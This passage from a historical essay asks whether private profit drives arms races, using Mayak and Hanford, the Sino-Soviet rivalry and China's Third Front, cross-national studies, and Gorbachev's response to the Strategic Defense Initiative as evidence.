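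The harm is also hard to measure. In Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released about 350 million curies, mostly in routine operation. Physics World, reviewing her earlier book, gives at least 200 million each. Even if the totals were equal, the doses people received could still differ. Big Think cites Soviet-era estimates that radiation from two isotopes was about 1,000 times higher in a river near Mayak than downstream of Hanford, where the Columbia diluted the waste far more.

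The Soviet Union was also poorer and usually behind, which gave it more reason to skip tests regardless of who owned its factories. The known cases are not a fair sample of either country's accidents. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA knew about the 1957 explosion by 1960 but kept quiet, partly to avoid questions about Hanford.

The closest comparison is between Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1, whose crews died within three months of each other in the same race. Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018) notes that both countries were ready to fly crews again by October 1968. The American investigation was public and the Soviet one was secret. Two accidents can't show which system was safer, but Soyuz 1 doesn't support the idea that engineers take more time when they have no shareholders.

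### Who paid for the damage?

Even under public ownership, Soviet officials did not personally bear the harm they caused. Suppose better waste tanks cost a plant one million rubles and save five million in medical care. The state as a whole gains four million, but the plant director has spent a million and may miss the plutonium target. The savings appear in another ministry's budget, perhaps a dozen years later, when the cancers would have developed.

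The aftermath of the 1957 explosion fits this account. About 3,000 workers quit. Brown reports that managers spent 11 million rubles reassuring residents of the plant's closed city, while guards kept contaminated vehicles out. In the countryside, officials planned to resettle more villages but found rebuilding them expensive, so they bought and destroyed the most contaminated food instead. The authorities took more care of skilled workers, whom the plant needed and who could leave, than of villagers.

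The Soviet state collected evidence of the harm. Doctors examined people from the Techa villages every year and kept records for four generations, while in Brown's view American officials avoided asking about such harm at Hanford. But Soviet doctors could be open with each other about this research only because the government controlled what anyone else learned.

A supporter of public ownership can fairly blame dictatorship for much of this and expect a democratic government to do better. But Hanford is evidence that democracy is not enough when a program is secret, because voters knew too little to object. Private ownership would not have guaranteed more care either. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm, but at Hanford the American government had taken on DuPont's unusual risks.

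The problem at Mayak also outlasted the command economy. The environmental group Bellona (2011) reported that managers knew about the danger to the river but spent money on loans, bonuses and a Moscow office instead of safer waste storage. Villagers the state never resettled have been suing the Russian government since the early 2000s, with little success.

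## China and the Soviet Union as rivals, and comparisons across many states

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to arm against China, another command economy and its ally by treaty since 1950. American arms makers' pursuit of profit may have contributed to the Soviet missile buildup, but it is harder to link to the tanks the Soviet Union sent to face the Chinese army. This rivalry is therefore a stronger test of the profit-motive explanation than the Soviet-American one, although many of the quarrels between China and the Soviet Union were about how to deal with the United States.

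### From nuclear aid to a nuclear rival

In January 1955 Premier Zhou Enlai told the Chinese cabinet that the United States kept atomic energy for military uses because arms makers could profit from them, while atomic electricity would hurt the owners of America's existing power stations. In the same speech he said that China could master atomic weapons with Soviet help. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) reprints the speech and uses Chinese and Russian records to trace what became of that help.

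China wanted the bomb mainly because of the United States, which had fought Chinese troops in Korea and protected the rival government on Taiwan. Nikita Khrushchev helped China because he was competing for power in Moscow after Stalin's death and wanted Mao Zedong's support. In 1954 he agreed to help only with peaceful nuclear research. In June 1957 he defeated colleagues who opposed him, and Mao quickly took his side. That October the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help with missiles.

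Soviet officials still tried to stay ahead of their ally. They let their specialists in China describe only a 1951 bomb design, and they delivered missiles that had already left Soviet service. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin told a general bound for China to lecture only on equipment the Chinese already had. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese weapons program, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated Soviet equipment and stay well behind.

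The alliance began to fail in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. Then an American Sidewinder missile, fired by a Taiwanese plane, landed in China without exploding. Soviet engineers wanted to study it, but the Chinese kept it for months and then handed it over without a crucial part of its guidance system.

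The model bomb sat under guard in sealed railcars while Soviet officials delayed its delivery, first by asking for a special storeroom and then by objecting to its security. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery because news of the gift could wreck talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev's anger over the events of 1958 mattered more. An earlier historian, Viktor Gobarev, believed Khrushchev had come to fear a Chinese bomb aimed at the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia doubt this, though their evidence also shows that Soviet officials decided China should master the technology as late as possible.

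By August 23, 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had left China, with only nine of 30 promised industrial projects complete. The Chinese named their bomb project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, and tested an atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. They tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years later. The same step had taken the Soviet Union four years and the United States more than seven. China had the advantage of knowing that the weapon was possible, but it was much poorer than either country, and by 1967 Mao's Cultural Revolution had thrown it into turmoil.

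Shen and Xia believe that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help, and that the withdrawal of that help slowed the program but may have made Mao more determined. The Soviet Union had offered to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons instead, but Mao didn't want to depend on that promise, and a shared economic system evidently did not make him trust it. Safety was not his only concern. In June 1958, before the shelling of Jinmen, he had told his generals that without the bomb "some people say you count for nothing".

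### The border build-up and the fighting of 1969

The two countries also disagreed about their border. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, describes 1964 negotiations that nearly settled much of it. Soviet negotiators accepted the main channel of the Amur and Ussuri rivers as the boundary, which would have given China about 400 islands, but Moscow would not sign until the two sides had settled other disputes. In July Mao complained to visiting Japanese socialists that Russia had taken vast areas from China and that China had not yet presented its bill. The talks collapsed. Mao later said he had been firing "blank shots" to improve his bargaining position, but Gerson doubts this explanation.

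The Soviet Union started reinforcing the Chinese border in 1965. The CIA, in *The Soviet Military Buildup Along the Chinese Border*, found very little change in regular Soviet forces there between 1962 and 1964. The table combines that study with Gerson's range for 1969 and later CIA figures for the other years.

| Year | Soviet divisions near the Chinese border |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1962 | 14 |
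| 1964 | 16 |
| 1969 | 27–34 |
| 1972 | 40 |
| 1976 | 41 |

The counts differ somewhat, since Gerson gives 14 divisions for 1965, but all show a large increase. Only two of those 14 divisions were ready for combat in 1965. By 1969 the force was much larger, with 270,000 to 290,000 men, and about half of it was ready. A treaty let the Soviet Union keep troops in Mongolia from 1966, and in 1967 it began deploying nuclear-armed mobile missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had more divisions near the border, about 59, but they were lightly armed and had to move on foot.

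By 1976 the divisions facing China, which was also a non-capitalist state, made up 24 percent of Soviet ground force strength. These divisions were cheaper than average, but they still received about 20 percent of new ground weapons.

On March 2, 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, an uninhabited, often flooded island in the Ussuri River. When Soviet border guards came to order a visible Chinese patrol off the island, the Chinese opened fire. The fighting killed 31 Soviet guards and an unknown number of Chinese. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the attack as aggression, and on March 15 they apparently started a second battle in retaliation. Soviet forces used at least 50 tanks and armored vehicles and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Each side thought it was defending itself, as in the security dilemma,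 although the Chinese ambush was also a deliberate attack.

In June 1969 Soviet bombers practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. In August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union was now seeking the leading capitalist country's reaction to an attack on another communist state. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, notes that American officials had sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

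American officials disagreed about how serious Davydov was. The State Department called his question a curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet strike well below even. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The Soviets may have been planning an attack, trying to frighten China, or both. They did frighten China, which had ignored their threats in the spring but agreed to talks that autumn. Mao and other leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing in October, and on October 18 China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to Gerson.

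### Factories in the mountains

China's most expensive preparation for war was the Third Front, a program to build heavy industry and arms factories deep inland. Mao proposed it in May 1964 after reading a military report that most Chinese industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where bombers could easily destroy it. According to Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front*, the state mobilized about 15 million workers and moved nearly 400 enterprises from coastal cities to hidden sites in the mountains.

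The chosen provinces received around 50 percent of national investment during the campaign, and 30 percent or less before and after it, according to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020). *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) reports that the campaign took almost 40 percent of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980. The encyclopedia article *Third Front (China)* puts the total cost at 205 billion yuan. Meyskens gives 20.5 billion, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point, because Meyskens also says the campaign cost more than China's first five-year plan and the Great Leap Forward combined.

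Much of this spending was a response to the United States. After the famine that followed the Great Leap, Mao's colleagues wanted to invest in farming, consumer goods and the coast. They firmly supported the Third Front only in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident led to open American intervention in Vietnam and made them fear a war with the United States. Meyskens also mentions hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops on the border, but the main Soviet build-up came later. The Soviet threat therefore helps explain why China continued the program more than why it began.

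Meyskens argues that Mao used international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance, and Mao soon took economic planning away from them. Defense Minister Lin Biao reportedly saw a benefit for the army too, telling a regional commander in 1969 that some border clashes would be good for its prestige. Chinese leaders, like Soviet chief designers, could benefit from a foreign threat without owning anything. But Mao's colleagues also had reason to fear an American attack, so his ambition doesn't show that he invented the danger.

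### Was it an arms race?

The rivalry fits Smith's broad definition of an arms race, since both countries acquired military capability because of the other. It fits less well with Richardson's picture of two arsenals driving each other upward, because the build-up on the border is better described as one-sided. The Soviet Union greatly increased its forces there, while China fell behind and did not try to match Soviet tanks or missiles.

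China's restraint came mostly from poverty. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) quotes Mao as saying there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Chinese leaders played down nuclear weapons in public but prepared extensively for nuclear war. They relied mainly on the threat of a long war against China's huge population to deter a Soviet strike.

Richardson's equations show how poverty can hide an arms race. Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.8 and a grievance of 10, but fatigue, the burden of paying for arms, is 1 for the Soviet Union and 4 for China. The Soviet Union then settles at about 14.3 units of arms and China at about 5.4. China has only three-eighths as many arms, even though it has the same grievance and reacts just as strongly to each unit of its rival's arms. A small arsenal is therefore poor evidence that a state doesn't want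 to compete.

The way China prepared also affected the arms race. A steelworks hidden in a Sichuan valley gave Soviet planners much less reason to build more missiles than a missile aimed at Moscow would have. Even if the Third Front was a terrible use of a poor country's money, it may have sped up the race less than spending the same money on missiles would have.

### Security, ideology and leadership

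Competition for profit cannot explain why China and the Soviet Union became enemies, but fear alone doesn't explain it well either. They already had a long border and unequal strength when they signed their alliance in 1950, and the Soviet military build-up began several years after the alliance had started to fail. The build-up then gave China good reason to be afraid, so security competition explains the course of the rivalry after 1965 better than its origins.

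Ideology and rank mattered more at the beginning. In 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes, and Mao defended Stalin, partly because the criticism threatened his own authority at home. Mao also came to think he was better qualified than any Soviet leader to guide world communism. He resented a relationship in which China had played the son and the Soviet Union the father. When Khrushchev proposed a jointly owned submarine fleet in 1958, Mao saw it as an attempt to control China militarily. China later even accused the Soviet Union of restoring capitalism.

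Power and ideology are hard to separate as motives for the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union. A Soviet diplomat's memoir recalls Khrushchev saying "Conflict with China is inevitable" on his return from Beijing in 1954, two years before the dispute over Stalin. If the memory is accurate, a contest for power was under way before the argument over doctrine. Ideology still accounted for much of the contest's intensity, because two communist governments could quarrel over who was the true heir of Marx and Lenin, a question that would hardly have divided, say, Britain and France.

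Having the same system could even increase the danger. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to stop political reforms there, then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. This claim, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, alarmed Chinese leaders because it applied to socialist states such as China but not to capitalist ones.

The United States influenced many of these disputes between China and the Soviet Union, including those over Taiwan, the test ban and whether communists could live peacefully with capitalist countries. A defender of the profit-motive explanation can therefore argue that the alliance might have survived in a world without capitalism. This is possible, but the two countries would still have had a contested border and ambitious leaders, and they would have had less reason to stay together without a common enemy.

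American pressure doesn't explain well why the Soviet Union added divisions on the Chinese border between 1965 and 1969. The United States didn't open relations with China until 1971 and 1972, so the prospect of facing both countries together cannot have caused the increase. The divisions also used men and weapons that the Soviet Union could otherwise have kept for a war in Europe.

### Wars among socialist states in the 1970s

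In Southeast Asia, rivalry between communist governments led to full-scale war. The Khmer Rouge, who took power in Cambodia in 1975, abolished money and private property and were probably further from capitalism than any other modern government. From 1977 their troops raided Vietnamese villages. Vietnam, which had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks. China, the Khmer Rouge's ally, attacked Vietnam in February 1979 and withdrew after about a month, with heavy losses on both sides.

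The governments again chose their partners more by interest than by economic system. Gelman (1984) found that the Soviet Union still supported Vietnam's hold on Cambodia, while increasing its own military presence in Vietnam and continuing to expand its forces on the Chinese border. The United States supported the Khmer Rouge's claim to Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

These wars refute the idea that modern states fight only for private profit. They are weaker evidence about technology races, because Vietnam and Cambodia fought mostly with weapons that larger countries had made. China competed with the Soviet Union for influence in the region, but not by racing to develop a new weapon.

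### Comparisons across many countries

These rivalries may have depended so much on individual leaders that they are a poor guide to others. Statistical studies reduce this problem by comparing many countries, but most researchers have studied war or the size of armies, and few have asked whether private profit makes arms races worse.

In *Why Nations Arm* (1989), the political scientist James Payne compared the number of full-time soldiers per thousand inhabitants in about 140 countries in the 1980s. On average, countries with Marxist governments had roughly twice as many as other countries. If profit-seeking arms makers were the main reason that countries militarize, we would expect the opposite.

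Payne's comparison has serious weaknesses. Many Marxist governments had come to power through civil war, and some, such as those of North Korea, Cuba and Angola, faced hostile neighbors or a hostile United States. Nearly all were dictatorships, which can conscript young men more easily than democracies can. Several also received Soviet weapons and money. So war, dictatorship or alliances could explain the difference. The number of soldiers is also a poor measure of a technology race. A country can have a huge army with old rifles, as China did, while a richer one replaces soldiers with expensive aircraft.

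In *The Capitalist Peace*, Erik Gartzke (2007) studied militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to wars, between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. Pairs with open financial markets, where money could cross borders freely, had fewer disputes. Once Gartzke accounted for this, along with how developed the countries were and how similarly they voted at the United Nations, democracy no longer seemed to make much difference. Gartzke reasoned that rich countries gain little from seizing land, and that governments can show they are serious by taking steps that frighten investors, which makes fighting less necessary.

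In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011), Allan Dafoe reexamined the statistics and found that the result for democracy depended on questionable modeling choices. With different choices, democracies again had fewer disputes with one another. Most countries with open markets were also democracies, so it is hard to separate any peaceful effect of capitalism from that of elections.

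Gartzke's data cover socialist states poorly too. The measure of financial openness came from the International Monetary Fund, which reported on its members, and the Soviet Union never joined. States can also be at peace and still race to build arms. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war for more than forty years while building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Britain and Germany had close financial ties before 1914 and still raced to build battleships.

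Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry asked in *Dictatorial Peace?* (2002) whether similar dictatorships avoid fighting each other, as democracies seem to. They divided dictatorships into military regimes, personal dictatorships and single-party states, and examined pairs of countries after the Second World War. No two military regimes and no two personal dictatorships went to war with each other. In some tests, pairs of similar dictatorships also had fewer militarized disputes than mixed pairs, but the results varied by type of dictatorship and were weaker than those for democracies.

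The single-party group is the most relevant to socialism, but it includes Mexico and Taiwan, where one party ruled for decades over a largely private economy. Most European communist states also belonged to the Soviet-dominated Warsaw Pact. Peace between Poland and Hungary, for example, could be a result of Soviet control, just as peace between Belgium and Italy could owe something to American protection.

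Other researchers have collected data on the arms races. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. Paul Diehl and other critics objected that Wallace had counted the two world wars many times by splitting them into pairs of countries, and Diehl found a much weaker link after changing the method. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, looked for races among long-term rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted a race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years, and found that races made disputes and wars more likely.

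These datasets were built to study whether arms races lead to war, and they don't separate countries with private arms makers from those without. They would also fit the Sino-Soviet case badly. Soviet divisions near China grew by about 18 to 25 percent a year between 1965 and 1969, but national totals don't show which rival those divisions faced.

Better data would not solve the shortage of cases. Counting generously, there were perhaps five hostile pairs of socialist states after 1945: the Soviet Union with Yugoslavia, Albania and China, and Vietnam with China and Cambodia. If one of the five had an arms race, the estimated rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 72 percent. Even that interval assumes the five cases were independent, but the Soviet Union was in three of them, and the Sino-Soviet quarrel affected at least three of the other four disputes.

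## Gorbachev, the Strategic Defense Initiative and a socialist state's exit from the race

The quarrels among communist governments show that states without private arms firms can start a military competition. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, tried to leave one while the United States was still developing new weapons. His record is therefore a direct test of the claim that capitalist pressure forced Soviet leaders to match every American program.

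### Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research program into ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. An official statement from the Reagan Library (2025) gives its long-term goal as "to eliminate the threat of ballistic missile attack".

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about 20 minutes before falling on their targets. SDI's planners wanted a layer of defense for each stage. The first layer was the most valuable, because one hit would destroy every warhead on the missile. But only weapons in orbit could reach a missile that soon after launch, so the planners studied satellites armed with lasers or small interceptors.

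The planned American missile shield worried Soviet leaders even though it was supposed to be defensive. An imperfect shield could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. Soviet officials also feared that lasers in orbit could hit targets on the ground. Westwick (*The strategic offense initiative?*, 2008) argues that historians have neglected this second fear, which had some technical basis. In 1985 two American analysts calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set cities on fire within minutes. A panel of American physicists then advised the State Department that such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, so the United States would have no reason to carry them out.

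This reasoning did not satisfy Gorbachev, who had written to Reagan in June 1985 that neither side "can or will rely on assurances of good intentions". While Americans judged SDI by its purpose, the Soviets judged it by what it could do, as the security dilemma would predict.

### The cheaper answer

Soviet scientists recommended an asymmetric response, meaning cheaper countermeasures instead of a matching system. The Soviet Union could add warheads, or release decoys that look like warheads in space. It could shorten the time a missile's engines burn, or spin the missile so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. It could also attack the satellites, for example with space mines that would orbit nearby and explode on command.

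Invented prices can show how the costs might compare. Suppose an American interceptor costs $20 million and can destroy one object. A Soviet warhead costs $10 million, including its share of a missile, and a decoy costs $1 million. The Soviet Union adds 1,000 objects, and the United States buys enough interceptors to destroy them all.

| What the Soviet Union adds | Soviet cost | American cost to cancel it |
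| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 decoys that the defense cannot recognize | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 1,000 warheads | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 1,000 decoys that the defense can recognize | $1 billion | Nothing |

In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said a missile defense was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding to the forces it had to stop. Whether a defense meets this test depends heavily on whether it can recognize decoys.

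Actual estimates were less favorable to the Soviet Union than this example. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) estimated that overwhelming the shield with more missiles would cost about 73 billion rubles over ten years, twice what the agency otherwise expected Moscow to spend on those missiles. That was also more than the roughly 50 billion needed for a ground-based Soviet defense of key targets. Attacking the satellites would cost much less, at under 10 billion rubles for a few hundred ground-based interceptors and about 6 billion for 60 space mines. The CIA did not judge whether any of these measures would work, and thought Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer were probably too optimistic for anything beyond a limited response.

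### What the defense industry proposed

Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who advised the Party's secretary for the defense industry, kept notes and copies of official documents on these decisions. The Hoover Institution now holds them in its *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct the Soviet response.

Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to evaluate laser and particle-beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also led a group of scientists who worked with American colleagues and published their doubts about SDI. But internal Soviet reports also recommended continued research on beam weapons, and Podvig thinks this may have helped the industry ask for more.

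On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two very large research programs, D-20 for ground-based missile defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the leadership decided to deploy its own shield. Many of the projects in them were already years old. SK-1000 even included the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher, probably because the industry expected a link to SDI to make its funding more secure.

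In December 1985, Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet Union was "not getting involved in any adventures" like Star Wars and that its countermeasures would be twice as cost-effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. The government had, however, approved D-20 and SK-1000 five months earlier.

Countermeasures could serve the industry's interests too. The design bureau that Vladimir Chelomei had led until his death in 1984 was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development. It proposed one called Albatros, whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid American defenses. Podvig describes the project as the bureau's way to get a missile of its own.

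### The failed launch of Skif-DM

The Soviet Union began Skif, a project to put a laser in orbit, in 1976, seven years before Reagan's speech. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, the defense ministry decided that Soviet technology could not shoot down missiles from space, so it assigned Skif to disable American anti-missile satellites instead, although none existed.

The laser was late, but in July 1985 the government ordered an early launch of Skif-DM, a test version without it. Engineers planned to release balloon targets in orbit, track them with radar and a weak laser, and test a system for venting the main laser's exhaust. They chose xenon and krypton for the venting test so that American observers would mistake it for a geophysics experiment.

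By the time the spacecraft was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States to keep weapons out of space. Officials canceled the weapon-related experiments in early 1987, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On May 15, 1987, the 80-ton spacecraft separated from its rocket, turned too far, fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific.

All work on Skif's successor had stopped by September. According to Smithsonian magazine, the failure and the expense gave opponents the arguments they needed to end the program. But officials had already removed most of the experiments, so Skif had clearly lost much of its political support before it flew. A success might even have been worse for Gorbachev, because it would have put a prototype Soviet space weapon in orbit while he was campaigning against American ones.

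### From Reykjavik to the cuts of 1988

Gorbachev had first tried to trade deep cuts in missiles for limits on SDI. At a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, he offered to halve strategic nuclear weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

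Reagan offered to share the finished missile shield, but Gorbachev replied dismissively that the United States would not even share milking machines. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) quotes a Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, telling the Americans that their plan required "an exceptional level of trust" and that the Soviet side could not accept it. This mistrust is good evidence for the coordination-failure explanation, because both leaders apparently wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and the deal's failure can be explained without any company's profits.

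Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans reached the Defense Council in July 1987. They included missiles with up to ten separate second stages, which would give the defense many more targets early in flight. By Soviet estimates, the program to attack American satellites would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison is misleading because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space program. Podvig also warns that all Soviet cost figures are unreliable.

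Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate without first stopping SDI. The dates only partly support this, because the leadership had already made its most important concession on February 26, 1987, when the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had recommended this in a memorandum the day before. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), his main argument was about Reagan's political position rather than Soviet security. He thought a scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major new offer could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Still, Soviet scientists had been saying for years that SDI could be beaten, so the leaders did not need a finished plan to believe it.

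In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 new SS-23s, which Soviet officials said could fly only 400 kilometers and so fell outside the ban. Many Soviet officers objected to losing them. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's sites, which reduced the need for the trust that Arbatov had found missing.

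A year later, Gorbachev announced large cuts without a treaty or any American commitment in return. On December 7, 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe within two years. The reductions would also include 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The Soviet Union had far more tanks in Europe than its opponents did, so it would still have a powerful army after these cuts.

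Gorbachev did not act as if he had to match every American weapon, even while SDI continued. When Reagan told him in December 1987 that the United States intended to deploy it, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money."

But this was only a partial exit from the arms race. The Soviet Union kept most of its nuclear weapons and continued its secret biological program. Westwick points out that Soviet negotiators went on linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests on the day the Politburo separated the missile talks from SDI.

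Richardson's equations show why restraint by one side can still help. In the baseline case, each country settled at 50 units of arms. If B alone halves its reaction, from 0.8 to 0.4, B settles at about 21 units and A at about 26. A's arms fall by almost half, even though A responds to B as before. The model shows that a country can slow a race without waiting for its rival to become less fearful, though it doesn't show that the United States would have responded this way.

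### Why Gorbachev stopped

Podvig found little support in the Soviet documents for the common American view that pressure from Reagan, and SDI in particular, led the Soviet Union to leave the arms race. Soviet negotiators had agreed to return to arms talks before their government seriously assessed SDI, and the dispute over it then made agreement harder. Few of the Soviet projects against SDI were new, so they probably put little extra strain on the economy. But the CIA expected a large response to compete with Gorbachev's plans to modernize industry, especially for microelectronics, so he may have worried about an expense that never materialized. American missiles in Europe were probably a more effective form of pressure. They could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet military supported the INF Treaty largely to get rid of them.

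Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, put more weight on economic decline and changes in world production. Soviet growth had been slowing for two decades, which made the heavy defense burden harder to bear. But economic trouble doesn't always lead a government to disarm. North Korea, another command economy, continued its nuclear weapons program through a famine in the 1990s. The economic explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. According to Podvig, Soviet officials did not pay much attention to moving military resources into civilian industry until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Gorbachev may well have worried about the cost earlier.

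Other scholars emphasize ideas. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues that international movements, including scientists' movements, influenced Soviet policy, and English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, defends the importance of the reformers around Gorbachev. Velikhov, who worked with Americans and had access to Soviet leaders, is a good example of the scientists Evangelista has in mind. Some accounts also credit Andrei Sakharov, who returned from internal exile in December 1986 and criticized the link between SDI and arms cuts in a speech that Gorbachev attended. Westwick doubts that one physicist, just back from nearly seven years of exile, could have changed national policy so quickly.

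Soviet policy depended on the leader as well as on scientific advice. Velikhov's group had reached its skeptical conclusions before July 1985, but the leadership approved the matching programs anyway, when Gorbachev had been in power for only four months. By the time of Reykjavik, he and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev could override important institutions when they prepared the Soviet position, according to a Hoover Institution study. He gained more freedom in May 1987, when a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square and gave him a reason to replace the defense minister and other senior officers. A different general secretary might have kept the arms race going despite the same economy and the same scientific advice.

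### Did it help to have no private arms firms?

In some ways, Gorbachev could end weapons projects more easily than an American president could have. No Soviet arms maker could finance an opponent's election campaign or ask a legislature to restore its contract. The government could usually end a project without formally canceling it, by withdrawing political support and resources until the work slowed and stopped, as happened with Skif.

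But Soviet industry resisted too. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end IS-MU, a ground-based anti-satellite weapon, to help its negotiators. The industry argued that the country needed the weapon in case the Americans deployed SDI, and won. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Podvig also found that political leaders were not confident they could control what the industry would build. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally dropped the link between SDI and long-range missiles in 1989 without approval from the agency heads who normally settled arms control positions, including the head of the Military-Industrial Commission.

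The United States also made large cuts, despite its private contractors. Its military spending fell from about 5.5 percent of national output in 1989 to about 3 percent in 1999. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons removed from foreign bases without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The government also reduced its planned fleet of B-2 bombers from 132 to 21. SDI had been losing funding even earlier. In November 1989 the Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* criticized Congress for cutting $5.6 billion from the program over five years.

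In the United States, private contractors and elected politicians saved some weapons from cancellation, much as Soviet officials did for IS-MU. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft for the Marines, but Congress kept paying for it.

Private ownership could also make it easier to leave the arms business. General Dynamics, one of the largest American contractors, sold its missile division in 1992 and its fighter aircraft division in 1993, and gave much of the money to shareholders. A Soviet director had no comparable reason to shrink an enterprise, because rank and resources depended on its size.

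The American cuts required less restraint, because most of them came after the Soviet threat had faded. Gorbachev began his while the United States was still a strong and well-armed rival. No American president of the Cold War made comparable cuts while facing such a rival, but most Soviet leaders didn't either, even though they had no private arms firms to stop them.

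## Military competition before capitalism: Warring States China and the Hellenistic navies

In the last four centuries BC, the kingdoms of China and the Greek-speaking states of the Mediterranean competed fiercely for military power, although, unlike the Soviet Union, they had no capitalist rivals to arm against.

### From chariots to conscripts

In the seventh century BC, Chinese noblemen fought from chariots, with squads of farmers on foot beside them. Mark Edward Lewis argued in *Sanctioned Violence in Early China* (1990) that violence later changed from an aristocratic practice into a political tool of the state. In the Warring States period, roughly 475 to 221 BC, the main rivals were seven large states: Qin, Qi, Chu, Yan, Han, Zhao and Wei.

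New weapons favored large armies. W. W. Norton's *Eastern Zhou China* attributes much of the fighting to new iron-smelting techniques, which made weapons cheaper and more lethal. The crossbow appeared around 350 BC. According to Macmillan's *New Technologies for War*, its bronze trigger let a foot soldier shoot farther than a rider with a light bow, and a farmer could learn to use it much faster than an ordinary bow. Macmillan explains that rulers therefore wanted more people to serve as foot soldiers and make weapons. Rulers also brought new land into cultivation.

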